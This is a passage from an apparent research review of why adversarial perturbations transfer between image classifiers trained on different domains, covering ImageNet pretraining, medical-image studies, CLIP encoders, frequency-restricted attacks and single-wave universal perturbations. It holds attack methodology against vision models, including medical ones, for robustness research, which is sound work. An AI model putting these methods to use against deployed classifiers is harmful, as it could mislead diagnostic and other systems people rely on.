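It is less certain how the small-image classifiers were trained. Zhang and colleagues call them "pre-trained", but only in the sense that they downloaded finished models from GitHub. The likely source is *pytorch playground*, a collection for beginners that covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN. Although nothing confirms it, these models probably started from random weights, because networks for pictures 32 pixels wide usually have their own small designs, which ImageNet weights do not fit.

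The table lists the training history of both networks in the main cross-domain experiments, along with the test on split ImageNet classes.

| Experiment | Surrogate's training | Target's training |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray surrogate, photograph targets | ImageNet, then X-rays | ImageNet |
| Photograph surrogate; bird, car and aircraft targets | ImageNet | ImageNet, then birds, cars or aircraft |
| Bird surrogate, car and aircraft targets | Probably ImageNet, then birds | ImageNet, then cars or aircraft |
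| Photograph surrogate, small-image targets | ImageNet | Small images, probably from scratch |
| Photograph surrogate, the sixteen targets of Li and colleagues | ImageNet | Comics, flowers, birds or food, from scratch |
| ImageNet split by class | One half of the classes | The other half |

In the first three experiments, both networks had learned from ImageNet. Attacks on features beat attacks on class scores more consistently on the bird, car and aircraft targets, which inherited ImageNet filters, than on the small-image targets. The inherited filters would produce this pattern, but the bird, car and aircraft photographs are also larger and their classes are more alike, which might contribute to it.

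Inherited layers are another possible explanation for why the bird generator did relatively well on aircraft and cars but poorly on CIFAR-10. The bird, car and aircraft networks were all pretrained on ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 network probably was not.

Networks with the same architecture can start from identical copies of ImageNet weights, while networks that can't use each other's weights may still have learned from the same photographs. The X-ray experiment is some evidence against identical copies as the main cause of transfer. ChexNet may have started from the same weights that the DenseNet-121 target still had, yet Naseer and colleagues found that target the hardest of the three to fool. Nakka and Salzmann's feature attack fooled DenseNet-121 slightly more often than their average target, so copies may matter more when the attack is aimed at features.

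### A controlled test on medical images

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) varied pretraining and kept everything else the same to find out how much it contributes. They used three datasets. The first contains 88,702 photographs of the retina, which the networks sorted by whether diabetic eye disease was advanced enough for a referral. The second contains 112,120 chest X-rays, the collection used for ChexNet. The third contains 327,680 microscope images of lymph-node tissue, some showing breast cancer that has spread.

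The study trained four Inception-v3 and four DenseNet-121 models on each dataset. Two of each started from ImageNet weights and two from random weights, and all eight learned from the same images. A surrogate and its target could therefore share a type of initialization, an architecture, both or neither. The attacks took either one step or 20, with a budget of about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Bortsova and colleagues used a stricter noise control than the Gaussian noise in the ChexNet experiment. They randomly shuffled the pixel values of the perturbations, which keeps the size of every change but destroys the pattern. At this budget, the shuffled perturbations had almost no effect on networks trained from scratch. The team did not run the control on pretrained networks.

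They measured performance as AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC of 0 means the network ranks every such pair wrongly. Without an attack, the pretrained networks scored 0.94 on eyes, 0.78 on X-rays and 0.87 on tissue. The networks trained from scratch scored 0.86, 0.75 and 0.87. The table shows the fall in AUC under attack, averaged over the two attacks and both architectures.

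| Architectures | Surrogate's start | Target's start | Eyes | X-rays | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
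| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

On eye images and X-rays, attacks transferred much better between two networks pretrained on ImageNet than between two trained from scratch. The difference persisted when the networks had different architectures and so could not have shared starting weights. Training separately on ImageNet must therefore have made Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 more alike.

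Pretraining might make a target easier to fool in general, or it might make the target resemble a pretrained surrogate, and the mixed pairs help to separate these two causes. On eye images the resemblance matters, because against a surrogate of the other architecture, a pretrained target lost only 0.08 when the surrogate was trained from scratch but 0.70 when it was pretrained. On X-rays both causes seem to contribute. Against a surrogate of the other architecture trained from scratch, the pretrained target lost 0.19 and the target trained from scratch lost 0.11. A pretrained surrogate raised the pretrained target's loss to 0.28. About half of the gap between 0.11 and 0.28 therefore comes from the pretrained target being easier to fool in general.

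Tissue was the exception, because two networks trained from scratch shared more weaknesses there than two pretrained ones. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretraining increases transfer when it also improves performance, because the network then keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet. Pretraining improved performance most on eyes, less on X-rays and not at all on tissue, which matches the order of its effects on transfer. But three datasets are very few for a correlation, and the tissue networks also had more than three times as many training images, which gave training more opportunity to overwrite their ImageNet weights.

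A second experiment supports the idea that the amount of new training data matters. Bortsova and colleagues trained targets on a tenth as many images and used surrogates trained on different patients. Pretraining now increased transfer on tissue too, although the attacks lowered AUC by only 0.06 with pretraining and 0.03 without, for the same architecture. On X-rays, AUC fell by 0.11 with pretraining and 0.01 without. The eye networks are harder to compare because the target trained from scratch had an AUC of only 0.61 before the attack, which left little room for a drop.

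This is the best available evidence that pretraining can create shared weaknesses, but it doesn't involve a change of domain, because the surrogate and target always had the same task and the same kind of image. With a small change to the design, one could attack the eye networks with perturbations computed on the X-ray networks and compare the pretrained pairs with those trained from scratch.

### How far the filters move during fine-tuning

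Inheritance can explain transfer only if ImageNet filters stay mostly unchanged when a network is trained on other images. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) measured how much the filters change during training on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They compared ResNet-50, which has about 23.6 million weights, with much smaller networks of their own design.

They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds mixtures of feature maps in one network that rise and fall together with mixtures in another. A score of 1 means the mixtures match perfectly. This is more useful than comparing weights directly, because two networks can learn the same filters in a different order.

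The next table compares pairs of trained ResNet-50 networks. In one column, both networks started from the same ImageNet weights, and in the other they started from different random weights.

| Part of the network | Same ImageNet start | Different random starts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.865 | 0.647 | 0.218 |
| First stage | 0.559 | 0.369 | 0.191 |
| Second stage | 0.421 | 0.277 | 0.144 |
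| Third stage | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.086 |
| Last stage | 0.313 | 0.276 | 0.037 |

Starting from the same ImageNet weights makes the most difference in the first layer and almost none by the last stage. The effect is therefore concentrated in the early layers, the ones the shared-features explanation concerns. It is still noticeable at the end of the second stage, where Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet-152.

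Raghu and colleagues also found that the first layer of ResNet-50 changes little even when it starts from random weights. In pictures, the trained filters still show traces of their random starting values, and first layers that were more alike before training were more alike afterwards. The network has so many weights that it can learn the task mostly by changing its later layers.

This weakens the claim that training on almost any images produces nearly the same early filters. Large networks trained on everyday photographs may reliably learn stripes and colour blobs, but a large network trained on retinal photographs can do well without replacing the random filters it started with. The filters in one of the small networks changed much more, but that network did not learn Gabor filters when trained from scratch. When it started with ImageNet's Gabor filters, training erased some of them.

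If the Inception and DenseNet networks in the medical attack experiment behaved like ResNet-50, those trained from scratch kept partly random early filters, while the pretrained ones kept their ImageNet filters. If shared features explain transfer, the pretrained networks should have more weaknesses in common, and they did on eye images and X-rays. The tissue results contradict this explanation unless the early layers of those networks changed much more.

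CheXNet probably kept many of its ImageNet filters. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained it with the same optimizer and initial learning rate that Raghu and colleagues used for retinal photographs. But CheXNet is a DenseNet-121, which has far fewer weights than Raghu's ResNet-50, and smaller networks changed more, so its filters may have changed more than the table suggests.

Pretraining also helps in a way that doesn't depend on filters. Raghu and colleagues drew random weights with the same average and spread as the pretrained weights in each layer. This destroyed every filter, but networks still learned faster than from an ordinary random start. Shuffling the pretrained weights worked about as well. A medical attack experiment with shuffled ImageNet weights could therefore show whether shared weaknesses come from inherited filters or from inherited weight sizes. Researchers could also copy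 only the first layer, then the first stage, and so on, to see when transfer begins to rise.

### CLIP and other public encoders

Many developers now start from a public encoder instead of an ImageNet classifier. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use. CLIP encoders train on web images and their captions, learning to give each image a list close to its own caption's list and far from the lists of other captions. A developer can then classify an image without training on the new dataset, by comparing the image's list with the lists for captions that name the possible classes.

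Shared encoders could cause the same problem as shared ImageNet weights, since an attacker can download the encoder a classifier was built on and compute perturbations on it. An earlier attack, AdvCLIP, assumes the attacker has this access. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tests a harder case, applying a single universal perturbation to nine CLIP encoders that were not available as surrogates.

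The method uses a pool of 16, 32 or 64 other CLIP encoders. At each step, it favours a few encoders that the current pattern misleads least, and adjusts the pattern to make their outputs for clean and perturbed images less similar. The perturbation budget is 12. The table gives the average share of accuracy that the nine targets lose on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 and datasets of cars, food and road signs.

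| Networks used to compute the perturbation | Accuracy lost (% of clean accuracy) |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, an image classifier | 42.0 |
| Several image classifiers | 50.8 |
| One CLIP encoder | 48.4 |
| Pool of 16 CLIP encoders | 69.2 |
| Pool of 64 CLIP encoders | 75.6 |

Patterns made with ordinary image classifiers did about as much damage as one made with a single CLIP encoder. OpenAI trained five of the nine targets from scratch on captioned images, so copied ImageNet weights cannot explain their weaknesses. However, the comparison has no random-noise baseline, and Gabor noise with the same perturbation budget might do similar damage without any surrogate.

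The pools of encoders did much better, but they were not entirely unrelated to the targets. The surrogates' training data included the collections used to train the four targets from other developers, so even a pool that left out the target could contain networks trained on some of the same data.

It is also doubtful that these perturbations work mainly through early features. Many of them look like buildings mixed with meaningless text, and those made with encoders trained on satellite and aerial images resemble such images. Because the patterns visibly depend on what the training images show, they probably disturb later features too.

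"Cross-domain" has a different meaning in these tests, because Huang and colleagues changed the images and the list of classes but kept each encoder the same across datasets. The results show that one pattern can mislead a general-purpose encoder on many kinds of image. They provide little evidence about whether separate networks for cars and road signs would share a weakness.

The same attack can affect programs built on the same encoder differently. Huang and colleagues also attacked systems that write captions for photographs. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use the same OpenAI encoder, which was not in the pool, but the strongest perturbation lowered OpenFlamingo's caption score by 53.3% and LLaVA's by 29.6%. The rest of the system evidently affects how much damage reaches the output. To measure the effect of copying itself, one would compute a perturbation on a public encoder and compare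 how much it harms classifiers fine-tuned from that encoder and equally accurate classifiers fine-tuned from a different one.

### Transfer between networks trained from scratch

Attacks can transfer within a domain without copied weights. Bortsova and colleagues trained Inception and DenseNet networks from scratch on images of different patients, and attacks between them still lowered AUC by 0.20 on eye images, 0.10 on X-rays and 0.13 on tissue images. The earlier noise control had lowered AUC by at most 0.01. But the drop on eye images was only 0.06 when the surrogate had half as many training images. Transfer that depends so much on the surrogate's training data may not hold between different kinds of images.

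ImageNet networks with different architectures give similar evidence, because none of them could have inherited its weights from another. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a common multi-step attack computed on ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16 succeeded on 57.9% of images against VGG-16 and 37.4% against Inception-v3. It succeeded on only 14.5% against a vision transformer, whose first layer works on whole patches. The transformer had learned the same classes, so shared classes alone do not guarantee much transfer.

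There is less evidence from separate domains. Naseer and colleagues split ImageNet in two, which rules out copied weights and shared classes, but both halves contain the same kinds of photograph. Li and colleagues came closer to a real test with their sixteen targets, because neither the targets nor the surrogates had inherited any weights. The attacks still caused many errors, though noise might have caused some of them.

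Feature attacks did worse here than attacks on class scores, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found. One possible reason is blurring. Another is that these targets had no inherited ImageNet filters for the feature attacks to exploit.

Inheritance could therefore explain much, but not all, of the published transfer. In the eye and X-ray tests with different architectures, networks trained from scratch showed about 40% as much transfer as pretrained ones. There is no comparable figure for transfer between X-rays and photographs. Naseer et al. and Nakka and Salzmann both used the ImageNet-pretrained ChexNet as the X-ray surrogate, so we can't tell from their results whether a network that had seen only X-rays would share any weaknesses with a classifier of photographs.

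## Perturbations restricted to low or high frequencies

Two networks trained independently could still amplify the same spatial frequencies. Several groups have filtered perturbations to find out which frequencies matter, though they mostly used ordinary photographs.

### Two ways to filter a perturbation

The discrete cosine transform rewrites a perturbation as a sum of waves. To filter the perturbation, an experimenter sets the amplitudes of the unwanted waves to zero and transforms back. For example, changes of (+10, −10, +10, +10) to a row of four pixels become four waves with amplitudes of about 10, −5.4, 10 and 13.1, from lowest to highest frequency. Keeping only the two lowest-frequency waves gives changes of about (1.5, 3.5, 6.5, 8.5), a gentle ramp. Keeping only the two highest-frequency waves gives about (8.5, −13.5, 3.5, 1.5).

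Filtering has side effects even in this small example. The ramp changes a typical pixel by less than 6 levels instead of 10, so it would probably be a weaker attack even on a network equally sensitive to all frequencies. The fast part exceeds the budget at one pixel, and clipping it would reintroduce some of the frequencies that the filter removed.

An experimenter can filter a finished perturbation to measure how much of its effect came from a particular frequency band. The experimenter can also build the filter into the attack, so that every step optimizes the perturbation within that band. The two tests can disagree because a band may contain strong perturbations that an ordinary attack never uses.

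### Low frequencies and defended networks

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, built the filter into the attack. Earlier low-frequency attacks had done well, but their smaller search space alone could have helped. To control for this, Sharma and colleagues compared four filters that kept the same number of frequency components.

The ImageNet images were 299 by 299 pixels, which gives 89,401 frequency components per colour channel. In the main setting, the low-frequency filter kept the lowest-frequency 128 by 128 block, or 18.3% of the total. The high-frequency filter kept about as many components by removing the lowest-frequency 270 by 270 block, which left a strip along the high-frequency edges. Of the other two filters, one kept a middle band and the other kept a random selection of rows and columns.

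The attack took one or ten steps with a budget of 16. One target was an undefended ImageNet network. Another was adversarially trained, meaning it was trained on perturbed images to learn to resist them. The remaining targets put the four best image-cleaning defences from a 2017 competition in front of the adversarially trained network.

Low-frequency perturbations outperformed those restricted to any of the other three bands in every setting, so the smaller search space does not explain their success. Against the defended networks, they transferred much better than unrestricted perturbations. The winning defence of 2017, a trained denoiser, gave no extra protection against them. But between undefended networks, the restriction did not improve transfer, and it weakened attacks computed on the undefended target itself. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses removed by adversarial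 training were mostly outside the low frequencies.

The networks studied in transfer between domains, such as classifiers of birds or X-rays, are normally undefended, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer low frequencies to an unrestricted attack on such networks. It shows that low frequencies are more useful than the same number of other frequencies, but the filters equalised only the number of waves, not their strength.

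The advantage over unrestricted attacks disappeared on CIFAR-10, even against an adversarially trained network. The table gives the success rates in per cent at a budget of 8. They appear to include the 12.9% of images that the network misclassified without an attack.

| Slowest components kept | Share of all components | Computed on the target | Computed on another adversarially trained network | Computed on an ordinary network |
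|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 100% | 54.6 | 38.1 | 14.4 |
| 24 by 24 | 56% | 48.1 | 33.1 | 14.4 |
| 16 by 16 | 25% | 46.4 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| 8 by 8 | 6% | 37.0 | 25.4 | 14.4 |
| 4 by 4 | 1.6% | 26.5 | 20.0 | 14.0 |

Every frequency restriction weakened the attacks from adversarially trained networks, but when the attack was computed on the target network itself, the lowest-frequency 1.6% of components still did about a third as much damage as the unrestricted attack. Perturbations from an ordinary network barely transferred. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference from the ImageNet results to image size, because an image 32 pixels wide lacks a wide range of frequencies to exploit.

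### Fourier sensitivity maps

A more direct approach is to measure a network's response to one frequency at a time. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, did this in four steps:

1. Create an image that contains a single wave, and scale it to a fixed overall strength.
2. Add it to each test image with a random sign, treating the colour channels separately.
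3. Measure the network's error rate.
4. Plot that error rate at the wave's position on a map of all frequencies, and repeat for the next wave.

A Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet were both highly sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency waves, and some waves cut the ImageNet network's accuracy below 30%. Training with random noise made both networks much more resistant to higher-frequency waves but somewhat less resistant to the lowest-frequency ones. Adversarial training had the same effect on the CIFAR-10 network. This helps explain why low-frequency perturbations worked so well against defended networks.

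The waves were strong, changing a typical pixel by about 32 levels on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet if each colour channel received the full stated strength. The ImageNet map stops at 31 cycles across the picture, but an image 224 pixels wide can contain waves of up to 112 cycles. "All but the slowest" therefore applies only to waves in roughly the slowest quarter of the frequency range.

Yin and colleagues also found that adversarial perturbations computed on an ordinary network, with no restriction on frequency, spread their energy roughly evenly across all frequencies. These perturbations look high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies.

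One of their experiments shows the limits of explanations based on frequency. They measured how strongly artificial fog changes each frequency in CIFAR-10 pictures, then made random noise that matched the fog's strength at each frequency. Training on this noise made a network more resistant to individual low-frequency waves, as intended. But its accuracy on foggy pictures fell, from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest.

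Fog and the noise had the same average frequency content but different spatial patterns. If frequency content alone determined the effect on a network, training on the noise should have helped against fog. This comparison resembles the test that randomises a perturbation's phases, except that it involves training and an everyday corruption.

### A single wave as a universal perturbation

A linear convolutional layer is most sensitive to single waves because a filter that slides over a wave returns the same wave, shifted and stronger or weaker. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that this also holds for a stack of such layers if the filters wrap around the image edges. Skip connections and normalization do not change the result, but layers that shrink the feature maps mix a few waves.

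Real networks are nonlinear, so they tested the idea by using single waves as perturbations. The attacker tries every frequency on one batch of images and keeps the one that changes the most predictions. This requires only the predicted classes. On ImageNet, they used one wave for all images and all four networks. These are the fooling rates in per cent:

| Perturbation | Budget | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
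|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Random noise | 20 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Single wave | 10 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Single wave, every pixel at the limit | 10 | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| Best universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 10 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |

A wave changes a typical pixel somewhat more than this kind of noise does, but the pattern also matters, because even noise with twice the budget fooled the networks less than half as often. On ResNet-50, the wave also did slightly better than the strongest generator that Naseer and colleagues trained against the chest X-ray network, a generator with a fooling rate of 33.7%. However, Tsuzuku and Sato chose the wave's frequency by looking at the four target networks, which gave it an advantage.

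They repeated the attack on smaller images, choosing a separate wave for each combination of dataset and network. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. Each cell shows the fooling rate of random noise, then that of the wave.

| Dataset | Budget | LeNet | Wide ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 55.8 / 90.2 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
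| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 5.4 / 12.5 | 11.4 / 48.1 | 8.3 / 83.7 | 12.6 / 56.9 |
| SVHN | 30 | 3.1 / 64.9 | 5.2 / 90.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5.0 / 63.3 | 8.1 / 82.3 | 6.8 / 72.2 | 5.4 / 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 13.0 / 83.4 | 26.4 / 93.7 | 25.9 / 95.8 | 22.5 / 72.3 |

Most of these networks have at least one very harmful frequency, but three of the four MNIST networks do not, even when large perturbations are allowed. The zeros for VGG on SVHN are odd, and a network that had failed to train and always predicted the same class would also produce them. Simple networks without convolutions mostly have no sensitive frequencies, which supports the idea that the weakness comes from sliding filters across an image.

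Nobody in this work ran the most useful experiment for transfer between domains, which is to choose a wave on one dataset and test it on another. Doing this with each dataset in turn as the source, and testing on all the others, would show whether networks from different domains share a sensitive frequency. The results so far show only that most convolutional networks are especially sensitive to some frequency, which may differ between networks.

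### Different datasets, different frequencies

On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato found that networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly resistant to high ones. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also had much of their energy in the low and middle frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises this work and that of Yin and colleagues as showing sensitivity to everything but low frequencies. That summary does not fit the ImageNet maps, which agree with each other after accounting for the high-frequency waves missing from Yin and colleagues' map.

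In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) kept the architecture fixed and changed the dataset. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and used a pretrained one for ImageNet itself. The perturbation frequencies that most influenced the network's highest class score were high on CIFAR-10 and low to middle on the other two datasets.

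Attacks confined to one frequency at a time supported this. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks were easier to fool with high frequencies than with low ones, while adversarially trained networks were easier to fool with low frequencies. On the other two datasets, adversarial training made the network more robust across the spectrum but didn't change the overall trend.

To find out which frequencies the networks needed for classification, Maiya and colleagues divided the spectrum into four bands and randomly deleted part of one band during training. Deleting 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. A network that can classify without low frequencies has presumably learned to use higher ones, which an attacker can then change.

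Maiya and colleagues saw the same pattern with VGG-16, so it was not limited to one architecture. They also found similar behaviour after shrinking the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images before training, which led them to attribute the difference to the datasets. The datasets still differed in their number of classes as well as in their images, from ten classes in CIFAR-10 to a thousand in ImageNet.

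Later measurements agree that the dataset matters but differ on some details. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks are vulnerable to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, while TinyImageNet networks are vulnerable mainly to low-frequency ones. The model matters too, since perturbations computed on a network that relied more on low frequencies were lower in frequency. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes the published results as contradictory and points to attacks that are stronger because they use both low and high frequencies.

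These comparisons changed different things, which limits what each can show:

| Experiment | Datasets | Networks | Most harmful frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | A different one for each dataset | All but the lowest, within the range mapped |
| Tsuzuku and Sato | Digits, clothing, CIFAR, ImageNet | Four convolutional networks per dataset | Varied; low and middle on ImageNet |
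| Maiya and colleagues | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, ImageNet | ResNet-18, with a check on VGG-16 | High on CIFAR-10; low to middle on the others |

None of the three groups tested X-rays, paintings or comics. But if the sensitive band differs between two collections of everyday photographs, a single shared band is a doubtful explanation for transfer between photographs and X-rays. A weaker frequency explanation is still possible. Ordinary perturbations contain energy at all frequencies, so the same perturbation might transfer between two networks even if one is sensitive to low frequencies and the other to high ones.

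### Why networks use detail that people cannot see

A network that ignored faint, high-frequency patterns would be harder to attack through them. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) argue that networks use such patterns because training rewards anything that predicts the class. They split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original to a person, and a high-frequency part, which a person can barely see. In eight examples, a ResNet-18 classified the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part incorrectly.

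Removing an image's high-frequency components is itself a perturbation. If a network classifies the full image correctly but misclassifies the low-frequency components alone, it cannot be robust to any perturbation budget large enough to allow the removal.

Eight examples are too few to show how much class information the high-frequency part usually contains. Wang, Wu and colleagues also trained networks on only one part and tested them on complete pictures. Networks trained on the low-frequency part got 62% to 77% right, depending on the frequency at which the pictures were split. Those trained on the high-frequency part learned their training images almost perfectly but got between 9% and 20% of the complete pictures right, when guessing would give 10%.

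This test made fine detail seem nearly useless because the complete pictures contained strong low frequencies that the networks trained on high frequencies had never seen. Yin and colleagues instead filtered the images in both training and testing. Their ImageNet network reached 50% accuracy using only high-frequency detail that was nearly invisible to people, far above chance with 1,000 classes.

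Networks can also do without most of this detail. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a filter that kept only about 4% of the frequency components, all of them low-frequency. It classified 70.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary network. Fine detail therefore adds a little accuracy when low frequencies are present, and nothing in ordinary training discourages networks from using it. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that networks learned mostly from low frequencies at first and picked up higher ones later in training.

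### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make a more general argument that does not depend on frequency. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, and consider two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

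It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Suppose a faint grating has a strength of +2 in every picture of one class and −2 in every picture of the other. The grating predicts the class perfectly, and the average of y·f(x) is 2. If a perturbation within the budget can shift the grating's strength by 5 in either direction, an attacker can push that average to −3. A network that relies on the grating will therefore be accurate on unperturbed pictures but easy to fool.

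Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain features of this kind. They took each training image, picked a new class at random, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network predicted that class. They then relabelled the image with the new class, so a person might see a dog labelled "ship". They trained a new network on a dataset of these images, and it classified ordinary, correctly labelled pictures with good accuracy, although the perturbations were the only useful link between its training images and their labels.

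This also suggests why perturbations transfer between models. Two networks trained on the same data are likely to learn the same fragile features, so a perturbation that alters those features causes both to make errors. Transfer between domains is harder to explain this way. A pattern that distinguishes dogs from ships need not help detect pneumonia, so there is no reason to expect an X-ray network to learn it. The explanation therefore fits the steep fall in fooling rates when Naseer and colleagues replaced an ImageNet surrogate with a chest X-ray network, but it does not account for the remaining transfer.

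Nakkiran made the main reply by constructing adversarial examples that contain no such features. A network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept the counterexample and say that fragile features are one cause of adversarial vulnerability, not necessarily the only one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. If that is right, they should transfer poorly, because a separately trained network has different weights. In that case, the objection weakens the theory more as an explanation of adversarial examples in general than as an explanation of transfer.

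*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features that are only artefacts of a dataset from those that are entangled with robust features, such as small patterns that accompany larger, recognisable ones. An artefact of ImageNet would be unlikely to occur in X-rays. But a small pattern that accompanies ordinary edges or surfaces might occur in many kinds of image, so a perturbation that imitates it could transfer between domains.

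Yin and colleagues think the invisible high-frequency patterns in their filtered ImageNet pictures are probably related to these fragile features. But the definition doesn't require a fragile feature to be high-frequency, and low-frequency patterns can also be faint enough for an attacker to overwrite.

### Smoothing the generator's perturbations

The closest test of frequency across domains is a by-product of *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. Zhang and colleagues tested the relativistic output-loss generator on their seven target datasets, with and without smoothing that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, smoothing raised the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.41% to 86.70%, removing most of the attack's effect. On SVHN, the remaining accuracy hardly changed, from 92.17% to 91.61%.

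The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the attack removed, averaged over all four surrogates. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft are also averaged over the three target networks.

| Target dataset | Image width (pixels) | Lost without smoothing | Lost with smoothing | Share of the loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 23.2 | 7.3 | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 34.7 | 15.9 | 46% |
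| Cars | 448 | 23.6 | 12.8 | 54% |
| STL-10 | 96 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 65% |
| Aircraft | 448 | 32.0 | 21.4 | 67% |
| Birds | 448 | 27.3 | 23.3 | 85% |
| SVHN | 32 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 95% |

Fine detail was clearly important for transfer to CIFAR-10, which fits the high-frequency sensitivity that Maiya and colleagues measured there. It was much less important on birds and apparently irrelevant on SVHN. Image size cannot explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because their images are equally small. The SVHN result is weak evidence, though, because the attack removed less than 6 points of accuracy to begin with, and random noise might have done the same.

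Smoothing is also a poor substitute for a clean filter, because it blurs the photograph as well as the perturbation. Naseer and colleagues, who introduced smoothing for this attack, applied it to the generator's whole output image and then clipped the result to the budget, so the blur can change each pixel of the photograph by up to 10 levels. This may be why so much of the attack's effect on birds remained after smoothing, since bird species often differ in fine markings.

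The order of the steps also matters, because smoothing before clipping weakens some perturbations by about half and others not at all. With the standard setting for this attack, stripes that repeat every four pixels keep about 45% of their strength after smoothing, and stripes that repeat every eight keep about 84%. If the generator produces four-pixel stripes that change the pixels by 60 levels, smoothing reduces the change to 27 and clipping reduces it to 10, the same as clipping alone. A change of 12 levels drops to about 5, whereas clipping alone would leave it at 10. Clipping after smoothing also adds new sharp edges.

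A loss of strength might therefore explain the CIFAR-10 result without any special role for high frequencies. Adversarially trained networks provide a partial check, because a perturbation that was merely weaker should do less damage to them as well. Naseer and colleagues trained generators against an ordinary Inception-v3 and measured success rates on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16:

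| Generator's training images | Target | Unsmoothed (%) | Smoothed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | ResNet-152, ordinary | 98.9 | 93.6 |
| Paintings | Inception-ResNet, ordinary | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| Paintings | Inception-ResNet, adversarially trained | 64.8 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152, ordinary | 98.1 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet | Inception-ResNet, ordinary | 97.5 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet | Inception-ResNet, adversarially trained | 36.4 | 68.9 |

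The same smoothing made the attack slightly less effective against ordinary networks and much more effective against the adversarially trained one, in agreement with Sharma and colleagues. A change in frequency must therefore explain part of the effect, at least within ImageNet. Larger smoothing windows lowered the success rate on both kinds of network, which Naseer and colleagues attribute to the loss of strength.

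To separate the two effects in transfer between domains, one could build the filter into the generator's training, as Sharma and colleagues built it into their attack, and give every filtered perturbation the same average change per pixel. A later generator comes closer to such a test by concentrating on the middle frequencies during training.

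## A generator steered to the middle frequencies

In *FACL-Attack*, Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) train a generator to attack classifiers in unseen domains by disturbing the middle frequencies of images. They assume that these frequencies carry information common to all domains, while low and high frequencies carry information specific to each. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the attack reduced the accuracy of bird, car and aircraft classifiers to 44.05%, compared with 51.07% for Zhang and colleagues' basic feature attack, which FACL-Attack extends.

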